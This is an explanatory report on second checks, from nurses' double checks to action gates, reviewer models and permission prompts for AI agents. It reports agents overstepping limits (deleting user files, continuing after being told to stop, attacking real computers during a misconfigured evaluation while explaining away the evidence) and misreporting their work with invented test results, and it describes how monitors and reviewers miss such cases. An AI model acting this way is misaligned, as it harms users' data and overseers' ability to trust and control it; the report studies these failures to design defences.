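| Less than 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

If one nurse misses 33.7 percent of errors, two independent checks at that rate should miss about 11 percent and find 89 percent. The pairs found 78 percent. Put into the formula, that shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, even though the nurses were checking separately. But this assumes that each nurse worked as carefully in a pair as alone, and they apparently didn't. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect an error when working in a pair. (The pair as a whole still found more, because it had two chances.)

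Correlation can't explain the result for the less experienced nurses. Even if two people miss exactly the same errors, the pair should do no worse than one of them alone. Either these nurses made less effort when they knew a colleague would check after them, or the drop, which was not statistically significant, was due to chance. Their detection rate was 26 percent higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair, which is further evidence of reduced effort.

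Independent checking added about five minutes to each set of drugs, and nurses told the researchers it wasn't feasible on a busy ward. Westbrook argues for ending compulsory double checks and letting nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement and had no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay among 4,417 patients over 40 months.

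The case against double checks as nurses actually do them is strong. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only three good studies, one of which showed a benefit, and no study that measured harm to patients. There is a much weaker case against truly independent checks, with which experienced nurses found 19 percentage points more errors. That improvement could well justify taking five minutes to check a drug that can kill. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, a review by McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), found that the evidence outside hospitals is thin too, and did not find two people to be better than one.

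### Checking while interrupted

A nurse giving a drug that the pharmacy has prepared is already a second checker, and a patient's question can interrupt the check. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014) studied such interruptions in a simulated chemotherapy unit in Toronto, where actors playing patients, relatives and colleagues interrupted nurses at set moments.

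Eighteen nurses did the same kinds of tasks with and without interruptions. About two months later, after half an hour of training, 19 nurses did them with interruptions and a set of new measures.

| Task | Nurses who erred, uninterrupted | Interrupted | Interrupted, with new measures | Significant improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a wrong drug name | 17% | 33% | 21% | No |
| Notice a wrong dose | 22% | 22% | 5% | No |
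| Notice a wrong volume in a syringe | 50% | 89% | 58% | Yes |
| Notice a wrong volume in a portable pump | 56% | 94% | 58% | Yes |
| Notice the wrong patient | 39% | 33% | 32% | No |
| Inject a drug by hand at the right speed | 44% | 89% | 32% | Yes |
| Set up and start an infusion pump | 0% | 39% | 5% | Yes |

For the injection, the researchers gave nurses a timer with a coloured area that shrank as time passed, so they didn't have to remember when they had started. Every nurse used it. For the infusion pump, the researchers marked out a no-interruption zone with a light that came on when a nurse stepped up to the pump. They also put up reminder signs and asked nurses to say the settings aloud, which nurses did only 53 percent of the time. Because nurses had all these measures at once, it's impossible to tell which ones helped.

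Speaking aloud was the only measure for identifying the patient, and it made no difference there. Nurses were supposed to read out the patient's details while comparing the drug label with the wristband, and did so 74 percent of the time. The names were similar, such as Pamela Chan and Patricia Chan, so a nurse could read one aloud and still think it matched the other. But interruptions hadn't increased identification errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether speaking aloud helps people who have been distracted.

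Nurses checked names, doses and volumes in a quiet booth, following a fixed order of steps and using a screen that required them to confirm each item. This reduced misses of the two volume errors to roughly the level seen without interruptions, but more than half of the nurses still missed them. The number of nurses who missed wrong doses fell from four to one, which looks promising, but the groups were too small to establish an effect.

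Prakash and colleagues kept the interruptions the same in both experiments, so the booth and the no-interruption zone could not keep people away, which is their main purpose. On a real ward they might work better because they could prevent interruptions, or worse once everyone has got used to the signs.

### Building independence into a check

Giving the second checker different information from the first is probably the most valuable way to make a check independent against capture errors. In the factory with the locking lids, a colleague would have to check the parts against the customer's order, because the loaded chart could be wrong. A second nurse should work out a dose from the original prescription and the patient's weight, not from the first nurse's notes.

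A second check that uses a different method helps if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Two hurried nurses who expect to see morphine can both misread a label. A barcode scanner can catch that error because expectation doesn't affect its reading, though it will miss a syringe filled with the wrong volume.

Having people check different things may also help, but for another reason. Each kind of error then has one checker, who may look harder because nobody else will. Masuda and colleagues describe an experiment by Shimakura and Tanaka in which three or more people checking the same details on envelopes found fewer errors than two did. When people sorting bottles each checked something different, such as the label or the size, adding people improved detection. Shimakura and Tanaka ran no statistical tests, so these results are only suggestive.

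Hiding the first answer is easy on a screen. In a workshop, someone has to wipe off the chalk or print a second form and then compare the two results, which creates another chance for error. In the experiment with the characters, software compared the results.

Delaying the second check can help when the cause of the first lapse is temporary. A ringing phone can distract two nurses who check a syringe together, but it may not distract a nurse who checks it ten minutes later. None of these experiments isolated the effect of a delay, and the second check still has to come before the injection.

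## Action gates for AI agents that fall back on routine

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, too many for a colleague to check one by one. An action gate is ordinary code that can check every command just before it runs. Like the locked lid on a parts box, it works after the wrong choice but before the wrong action. This section first considers whether agents make anything like capture errors, then how well gates work.

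### Failures that look like slips

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most of the agents were coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which work directly on the user's computer. In 158 of the reports, somebody had suffered harm. The others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated, or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone.

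The model was a cause in 168 of the reports. The other causes were in the software around it or in how users reviewed its actions. A report can count in more than one row.

| What went wrong in the model | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It took a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files that the user had asked it to archive |
| It ignored an instruction | 38 | It later admitted that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" |
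| An instruction had dropped out of its working text | 28 | The session grew long, and the software shortened the text |

An agent's working text holds the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and their results. When the text gets too long, the software condenses the older parts and can drop an instruction, which even a better model then can't follow. Ignoring an instruction that is still in the text is a different problem, closer to that of Freed and Remington's air traffic controller, who has the runway closure in memory but never recalls it.

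Some of the wrong actions fit Norman's definition of a slip. One agent was trying to delete a file named "~", which normally stands for the user's home directory on a command line. The agent didn't mark it as a file name, so the command deleted the home directory. Nearly every other file can be deleted without that marking, so the agent may have fallen back on the usual way of writing the command instead of the one this file needed.

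In 40 percent of the reports that made clear whether the user recovered the data, some or all of it was permanently lost. Agents wiped entire drives and irreplaceable personal documents. One user had turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. In 68 percent of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

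These are failures that people chose to report, so they can't show how often agents fail. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) instead examines complete records of 900 runs, in which three models each attempted ten kinds of task 30 times. The tasks were ordinary office jobs, such as creating folders or finding a figure in a database.

Roig found that agents failed in four recurring ways. They acted before checking, for instance by guessing how a database was organized instead of looking. They substituted a plausible item for one that was missing. Irrelevant data misled them. Under heavier workloads, they produced malformed commands or got stuck in loops.

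The first two patterns are the most like capture errors, because something typical replaces what is particular to the case. An agent that guesses a column is called "customer_id" will usually be right, as will a driver who goes straight on at the junction. The three models date from 2025 and current ones are far more capable, so the patterns are more informative than how often they occurred. Size alone didn't prevent them, and on some tasks a model with 400 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 32 billion.

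### Limits of the comparison

A failure that looks like habit may have another cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent failures into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as the available tools, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. Several can combine in one incident.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that usually looks up a customer's orders before giving advice, but sometimes gives generic advice because the order system limits how many lookups it will accept. From the agent's answer alone, this looks like a lapse into routine, but a log of its tool calls would show the failed lookup. They therefore want companies to keep such logs, which public incident reports seldom include, and make them available to investigators.

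The same doubt applies to the agents that deleted files instead of archiving them. They may have slipped into a more common operation, or they may have misunderstood the request, which would be a mistake rather than a slip. A proper test would vary how familiar the competing routine was and check whether errors rose with familiarity, as they did when Loft and Remington varied how often people handled planes in the usual way. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Roig set out to do that.

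Agents also differ from people in ways that affect the choice of defense. They don't get tired or bored, but their performance can still get worse in a long session, partly because instructions drop out of the working text. Putting the instructions back might fix that, but rest wouldn't.

An action gate can stop an agent from deleting a home directory whether the agent slipped, misunderstood the user or never had the instruction.

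### From proposal to action

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket.

1. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool, such as "cancel reservation", and the details it needs, such as the booking number. Nothing has happened to the booking yet.
2. The program that runs the agent's tools holds the call and passes it to the gate.
3. The gate looks up what its rule requires. This may be the record of earlier steps, the current state of the booking, or both.
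4. The gate lets the call run, refuses it with a reason, or sends it to a person to decide.
5. The model receives the result or the reason for the refusal and chooses its next step.

In Norman's terms, a gate is an interlock if its rule concerns the order of actions, and a lockout if the rule forbids an action outright. Like any forcing function, a gate can block only what it can detect. Software makes some of this detection easier, because code can read the name and details of each tool call.

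The program that runs the tools, not the agent, should write the record of earlier steps. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent gave a false account of what had happened, including invented test results, in 11 percent of the reports that describe its reaction. A gate that accepted the agent's statement "I have checked the backup" as proof would have the same weakness as a checklist that accepts "set" as an answer.

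### A backup rule, step by step

An action gate might forbid an agent from deleting a database table unless a person or program has verified a backup made since the table last changed.

Suppose an agent tests database changes every night by copying a table, changing the copy, running the tests and deleting the copy. Tonight its task is to change the live customer table. The steps are almost the same until the tests finish. The agent should then stop, but its usual next step is to delete the table it changed.

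To apply the rule, the gate compares the table's current version number with the version recorded for the backup. The database raises a table's version number by one with every change. The verification tool restores a backup on a spare machine, checks that the data is complete, and records which version it found.

| What the agent does | Version of the live table | Version in the latest verified backup | Gate |
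|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up the table and has the backup verified | 412 | 412 | No deletion to check |
| Changes the table | 413 | 412 | No deletion to check |
| Runs the tests, then proposes to delete the table | 413 | 412 | Refuses |

A simpler rule that only required a verified backup to exist would have allowed the deletion and lost the night's change. The refusal should include a reason the agent can use, such as "The latest verified backup holds version 412, but the table is at version 413."

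That reason might lead the agent to notice that this table isn't one of its copies. Or the agent might make and verify a new backup, as the rule requires, and propose the deletion again. Both numbers would then be 413, and the gate would allow the deletion. The company's website would stop working until someone restored the table, but the customers' data would survive. The rule makes the wrong deletion reversible but doesn't check whether anyone wanted the table deleted.

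A gate has to check a backup file's contents as well as its existence, because the file may be empty or damaged. A gate that checked only whether the file existed would have the same weakness as the factory device that sensed only whether a worker had picked up a screw.

If the gate can't get the version number, perhaps because the database isn't responding, it should block the deletion. Letting the deletion through would keep work moving, but waiting ten minutes to remove a table rarely does much harm.

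Zhong and colleagues built a more general form of reversibility into the file system. Their software, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and go back to an earlier state. In 11 tasks where a command had a hidden destructive effect, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the change looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password and sent it to someone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

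### Rules about order

The backup rule requires one action to come before another. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules and a system, Agent-C, that enforces them. Its main example is a shop's customer-service agent that must identify a customer before opening an order.

A "before" rule in Agent-C has four parts: the action it governs, a condition for when the rule applies, the earlier action that must be in the record, and a condition that links the two. With invented tool names, a rule that an agent may delete only tables it created itself would look like this:

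```
before(delete(table = t), True,
       create(table = u), u == t)
```

"True" means the rule applies to every deletion. The rule would have blocked both attempts to delete the customer table, because the record contains no step in which the agent created the table. It would also apply to a case in Zhong and colleagues' collection, in which a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created and the agent deleted all the project's code.

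The backup rule needs the current state of the table as well as the record:

```
before(delete(table = t), True,
       f: verify_backup(table = u),
       u == t && output(f) == state(version(t)))
```

The last line requires the verified backup to be of the same table and to contain its current version.

When the model produces a tool call, Agent-C adds it provisionally to the record. It then translates the record and the rules into logical formulas and runs a solver, a program that checks whether the formulas can all be true together. If the call would break a rule no matter what happened afterward, Agent-C discards it and has the model try again, up to a limit. If Agent-C has access to the model's inner workings, it can discard only the faulty part of the call.

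Kamath and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, with another language model playing the customer.

| Model and setting | Runs that followed every rule, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
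| GPT-5, shop | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% |

The perfect scores for following rules aren't surprising, because the system was designed to block every forbidden call. They also don't measure whether agents follow rules that nobody wrote down. It is more interesting that the agents completed more tasks, since the blocks could have gotten in their way. The gain was largest for Qwen3-32B, which broke the rules most often, and some of the gains for the stronger models were small. With Qwen3-32B, tasks took about 44 percent longer on average.

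Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data while it works, which is often false for a live database. A new customer could sign up just after the gate compares the two version numbers, and the deletion would then destroy a record that isn't in the backup. To prevent this, the company could block other changes from the start of the backup until the deletion finishes, or have the database compare the versions and delete the table in one indivisible step.

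### Four gates at a simulated airline

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested simpler gates, each a short piece of code for one rule. They used a similar airline simulation in which the tools carry out any properly formed request. If the agent requests a cancellation that airline policy forbids, the tool cancels the ticket and reports success. In 78 percent of failures with gpt-4o-mini, the cheaper of two models, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

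One gate checked whether the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allowed a cancellation. Another blocked changes to the number of passengers, and a third checked changes to baggage. The fourth blocked changes to any record the agent hadn't read in that session, which addresses the pattern Roig described of acting before checking.

With the gates, gpt-4o-mini's success rate across 50 tasks rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with three times as many runs and got almost the same gain. The share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent, which matters to a company that gets only one attempt with each customer.

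The improvement appeared mainly in tasks where a gate blocked at least one action, as expected if the gates caused it. Success in those 26 tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could easily be chance.

For the stronger model, gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from almost zero to 21 percentage points. Current models are even stronger and may need the gates less often, but the gates still refused calls from gpt-5.2 in 43 of 250 runs.

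The individual gates varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues checked whether each refused call was part of a correct solution to the task. They included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that they had left out of the main experiment.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 |
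| Passenger number | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate applied its rule consistently but was nearly always wrong. Consistency doesn't help when the rule is badly written, as drivers found when a bag of groceries kept their cars from starting. Removing any one gate from the full set of five raised the success rate, except for the cancellation gate, whose removal lowered it. Even the passenger gate, which never refused a legitimate call, didn't help agents complete more tasks. It may still be worth having, but only if an improper change would do serious harm.

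After a correct refusal, the agent may still not find a correct alternative. In one task the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that blocking most unsafe steps can still leave few tasks completed safely and correctly, although this finding rests on a single study.

The gates have the independence that second checks by people often lack. In one task, the simulated customer gives a false account to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks only the booking data, so the customer's account cannot affect it. Without gates, agents handled this task correctly at most once in 16 attempts, and with gates they did so every time.

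Reddy and colleagues consulted the airline's policy while writing the gates and tested them on a single set of tasks, so the gates might do less well on new ones. They also didn't separate the effect of blocking an action from the effect of giving the reason. If an agent mainly benefits from learning that a fare isn't refundable, a message without a block might achieve some of the same gain.

Action gates had no added benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests. A company that controls its own tools can therefore build the rule into them, just as a microwave oven has switches in its door latch that keep it from running while the door is open.

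### Rules that no gate can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced by any gate, however well it is coded. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate can enforce a rule only if every breach happens at a definite step that the gate can recognize from the record and the information available to it.

A daily limit on transfers meets this condition. If the limit is $1,000 and the agent has already sent $900, the gate can refuse a $200 transfer because it would exceed the limit. The backup rule also meets the condition, because the breach happens at the moment of deletion.

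A gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" without also refusing payments that the agent would have confirmed. An agent that has paid but not yet sent a confirmation hasn't broken the rule, however long the gate waits, because the confirmation could still come. Agent-C can express rules about later steps, and it can report an error if the agent tries to finish before completing a required step, but it can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

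To work as a gate, a rule should be written so that an agent would break it by taking a specific action. For example, a company could require confirmation before a payment, or refuse a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first. Similarly, "back up the table before deleting it" works as a gate because it applies when the agent tries to delete the table, while "make sure there is always a way to recover the table" does not work because it isn't tied to a specific action.

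Other rules depend on what a text means. In Ray's example, an email assistant must not send personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the recipient against the list, but deciding whether a paragraph contains personal information takes judgment. A gate can use a language model to decide, but the model will sometimes be wrong, and making it miss fewer violations means blocking more legitimate messages.

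This trade-off can be severe. Ray had language models judge 97 ordinary requests and 35 possible attacker goals. One model, set to miss no more than 10 percent of the attacker goals, missed about 1 percent but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary requests. The method has to be cautious when it has so few harmful examples to learn from, so a larger set would probably give a less extreme result. Still, someone would soon switch off a gate that blocked this much ordinary work.

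Ray also shows why testing a gate on old records isn't enough. Two agents could behave identically without a gate, but after a refusal one might stop while the other proposed a different forbidden action. This difference wouldn't appear in records from before the gate, so the developer has to run the agent again with the gate in place.

### Test systems wrongly connected to the internet

People can believe a lockout is in place when it is missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the company's Claude models had to break into a fictional firm's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The test systems, built by an outside partner, were supposed to have no internet connection, so that the models could attack only the computers in the exercise. The models were told there was no connection, but the systems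 had been misconfigured and it was open. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew, and the models gained access to real organizations' computers.

Anthropic found these cases in July 2026 by searching about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January. At least some of the test systems were therefore open to the internet about six months before anyone noticed.

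It probably took so long for the same reason as with the takeoff warnings that had no power. A system with a working lockout looks the same as one without until something tries to cross the boundary. Most of the time nothing did, so a long run of uneventful tests was poor evidence that the systems were sealed.

Anthropic first considered the incidents mainly an operational failure, but its September assessment found that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Their behavior was not a capture error, since attacking computers was the task they had been given. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the systems had been isolated as intended.

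Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test system. The company now wants testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation. A simple version would be a script on the test machine that tries to reach an outside address and blocks the evaluation if it gets an answer. This would make the verification an interlock, so it wouldn't depend on a tester remembering to look.

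Anthropic also recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the lockout fails. The original wording would then be false, and it gives the model a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

Anthropic has added a second layer that works during the test. A classifier, a model trained to recognize particular behavior, checks for attempts to leave the test system and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the classifier is a model, it can make kinds of errors that a connection test can't. Anthropic tried a different monitor on the records of the incidents, using it to judge the models' written reasoning after the fact. That monitor missed the most worrying case because it wrongly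 concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

The backup gate needs the same kind of test. Each morning, a script could create a dummy table with no backup and try to delete it through the gate. If the table disappears, the gate isn't working, and the agent shouldn't start.

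## Checklists, restated rules and human approval for AI agents

An action gate enforces only rules written as code, but agents get most of their instructions in ordinary language. Many agents also ask a person to approve their riskier actions. These instructions and approvals resemble the checklists, spoken calls and second checks that people use, but the reason a defense works for a pilot or a nurse may not apply to an agent.

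### Written procedures and to-do lists

Companies often give agents written procedures, called skills, for particular kinds of tasks. Some coding agents also write a to-do list at the start of a job and tick off the items as they go.

A paper checklist saves a pilot from recalling each item. An agent's procedure is usually in its working text, but it may be a long way back, or the software may have dropped it to save space. A to-do list can help by repeating the remaining steps close to where the agent is writing. But the agent ticks the items itself, so a tick is no better evidence that a step was done than a pilot's reply of "set".

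An instruction to stop and ask has the same weakness. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints enforced by the software around the agent from those that exist only as instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

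### A checklist run from outside

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSENTRY*, moved the checking outside the agent. In one of their examples, a procedure for comparing economic statistics includes an early step that converts quarterly and annual data to the same frequency. An agent that had already done the task correctly sometimes skipped this step on later runs. In another case, someone reworded the request without changing its meaning, and the agent used a smoothing setting of 100, which is meant for annual data, instead of the 1,600 that the procedure specified for quarterly data. Either failure could be a capture error, but there is no evidence of which version the models had practiced more.

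SkillSentry first has a language model turn the written procedure into a list of steps and prerequisites. The model also reads records of earlier runs, both successful and failed, and adds tips and warnings to individual steps. SkillSentry then follows the agent as it works:

- When the agent reaches a step, SkillSentry inserts the tips and warnings for that step into the working text.
- If the agent tries a later step too early, SkillSentry refuses and names the missing one.
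- If an action resembles one that went wrong in the past, SkillSentry refuses it once and gives the reason. If the agent proposes it again, SkillSentry lets it through.
- When the agent announces that it has finished, SkillSentry sends it back if a required step is missing.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 15 procedures with Claude Code and Codex, each running two models. The average success rate rose from 62.6 to 77.7 percent, and results varied less between repeated runs. The agents used about 9 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process. The researchers also tested versions with one part changed.

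| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 62.6% |
| SkillSentry without tips and warnings | 65.3% |
| SkillSentry without the list of past failures | 68.4% |
| All the guidance given at the start | 73.5% |
| Full SkillSentry | 77.7% |

Without the tips and warnings, SkillSentry still kept the steps in order and stopped the agent from finishing early, but that added less than three percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore depended on advice drawn from earlier runs. This makes SkillSentry partly a form of training, unlike a pilot's checklist, which contains only what the pilot already knows.

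The last two rows are better evidence about checklists because the guidance is the same in both. Giving the agent that guidance step by step worked better than giving it all at the start, just as a checklist before takeoff helps more than a briefing that morning.

Lu and colleagues kept only tasks that every pairing of agent and model had completed at least once in five attempts. This makes the results more relevant to slips, since the agents could do the work but did it unreliably. However, SkillSentry counts a step as done once it detects the right kind of commands, whether or not they produced the right result. It also lets actions through if its code crashes, so somebody has to check that it is still running.

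### Restating a rule and then breaking it

Calling can help a worker notice when an action contradicts what they have just said. An agent can likewise write out a rule before it acts. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used simulated poker games between language models to test how agents act after doing so.

Before each move, the agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning and the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it). It then restated a rule and announced a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the bet).

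In one poker hand, the agent put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule correctly. The rule required a raise because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217, but the agent called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3 percent). In 217 of them, it chose a more cautious move than the rule required. Errors in comparing the numbers would have produced bolder moves as well as more cautious ones, so a general tendency toward caution seems to have overridden the rule, somewhat like a capture error. But the agent gave a reason for its choice, and calling with a middling hand can be sensible poker, so it may have departed from a crude rule on purpose.

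Wang then added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically and not to add caveats about the hand. In a side-by-side test, this cut misapplication from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions. Nearly all the remaining errors were still too cautious. Another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplied the rule in only 3.1 percent of decisions without the extra instruction. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so its rate is weak evidence about current models. But the difference between the two models suggests that developers should measure the misapplication rate for the model they use.

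The poker agents nearly always carried out the decision they had announced. The move contradicted the announcement in 0.7 percent of cases for Haiku and 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Pointing-and-calling guards against this kind of error in people, but the agents' errors came earlier, in going from the rule to the decision, and stating the rule did not prevent them.

A safer design would have the agent state the numbers and ordinary code apply the rule. But this works only if the numbers are right, and in 31 percent of Haiku's decisions the stated chance of winning was off by more than 0.15.

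### A fresh reading before acting

In Haga's experiment, pointing brought people's eyes to the target. An AI agent can do something similar by making a tool call that reads the current state of a file or database just before changing it. Otherwise it relies on the text already in its context, where an old reading or a guess can look the same as a current fact.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Checking the job's owner first would have served the same purpose as pointing at the label on a machine.

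Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built ECLoop, a system that makes agents look before they edit, for example before they fix a function that returns dates in the wrong format (*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*).

1. A language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, and lists what the agent should examine. One condition might be to look at every part of the program that calls the function before editing it.
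2. When the agent proposes to edit the function, ECLoop uses a map of the code to find those callers. Suppose there are three.
3. ECLoop checks the record of the agent's commands and their output. If the agent has opened only one of the callers, ECLoop holds the edit and names the other two.
4. The agent opens them and finds that one relies on the old format. It can then change its plan before it has broken anything.

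Only the first step uses a language model. Ordinary code does the checking and ignores the agent's statements about what it has examined.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on 500 real software problems.

| Model and agent program | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex | 40.4% | 50.8% |
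| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex | 74.8% | 79.8% |

The agents also used 1 to 12 percent fewer tokens, apparently because they wasted less work on bad edits. In a smaller test on 100 problems, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when ECLoop pointed out missing evidence but didn't hold the edit. Advice alone was less effective than holding the edit, though a test this small only roughly measures the difference.

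ECLoop holds an edit at most three times and then lets it through. With mini-swe-agent, the two models solved 68 and 33 problems that they had failed without ECLoop, but each also failed nine that it had solved without it. Most of these failures came from agents that kept proposing an edit until ECLoop let it through.

ECLoop can confirm that the agent opened a file, but not that it understood the contents. Its conditions also check whether the agent has looked, but not how recently. An outdated reading is more of a problem in a live database than in a code folder that nobody else is changing. For a database, the rule should require a reading taken after the latest change, as the backup rule did.

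The checking software can also look up the current state itself. Claude Code now uses a language model to review proposed actions before they run. If a command could discard unsaved changes to code, the model gets the current status of the files, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Do reviewing models share the same errors?

Xu and colleagues also had the model review its finished work and revise it up to three times. The share of problems solved fell slightly, from 56.2 to 54.8 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 75.8 to 74.0 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. Those drops could be due to chance, but the review didn't help much. The model had already chosen a repair before the review began, and it tended to miss the same errors when checking the result.

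Different language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model may be a less independent check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws on two large sets of multiple-choice answers and a résumé-rating task. On one set, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced a match 33 percent of the time.

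Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers a little more often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies. A more accurate model may therefore be a less independent reviewer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same error.

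More recent work supports this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges (models that evaluate other models' output) from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much shared errors weaken a panel of judges. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges soon adds little, and at the same correlation 100 judges would equal only about 2.5 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

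These studies used exam questions and grading tasks, so the overlap could be larger or smaller when a model reviews a proposed deletion. But a company shouldn't assume that a reviewer model from another supplier provides an independent check.

Changing what the reviewer sees may help more. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a judge's usefulness depends more on how it is connected to the task than on which model it is. Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, much as Masuda and colleagues hid the first checker's red marks. The reviewer did worse on risky actions when it saw the explanations and results.

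That reviewer still missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the code's shared history. The agent may well have misread the user in the same way. If so, hiding its explanation from the reviewer wouldn't help, because both models read the user's words.

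### When approval becomes a habit

A person who approves an agent's actions is also a second checker, and may see hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, then reported 97 percent in August 2026. As with drug warnings, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are safe. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do read some requests, though they may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach.

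A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

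Habituation would produce this decline. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see the dangerous prompt, so those who saw it late may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic published the result while making its automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to make 13.6 percent reassuring.

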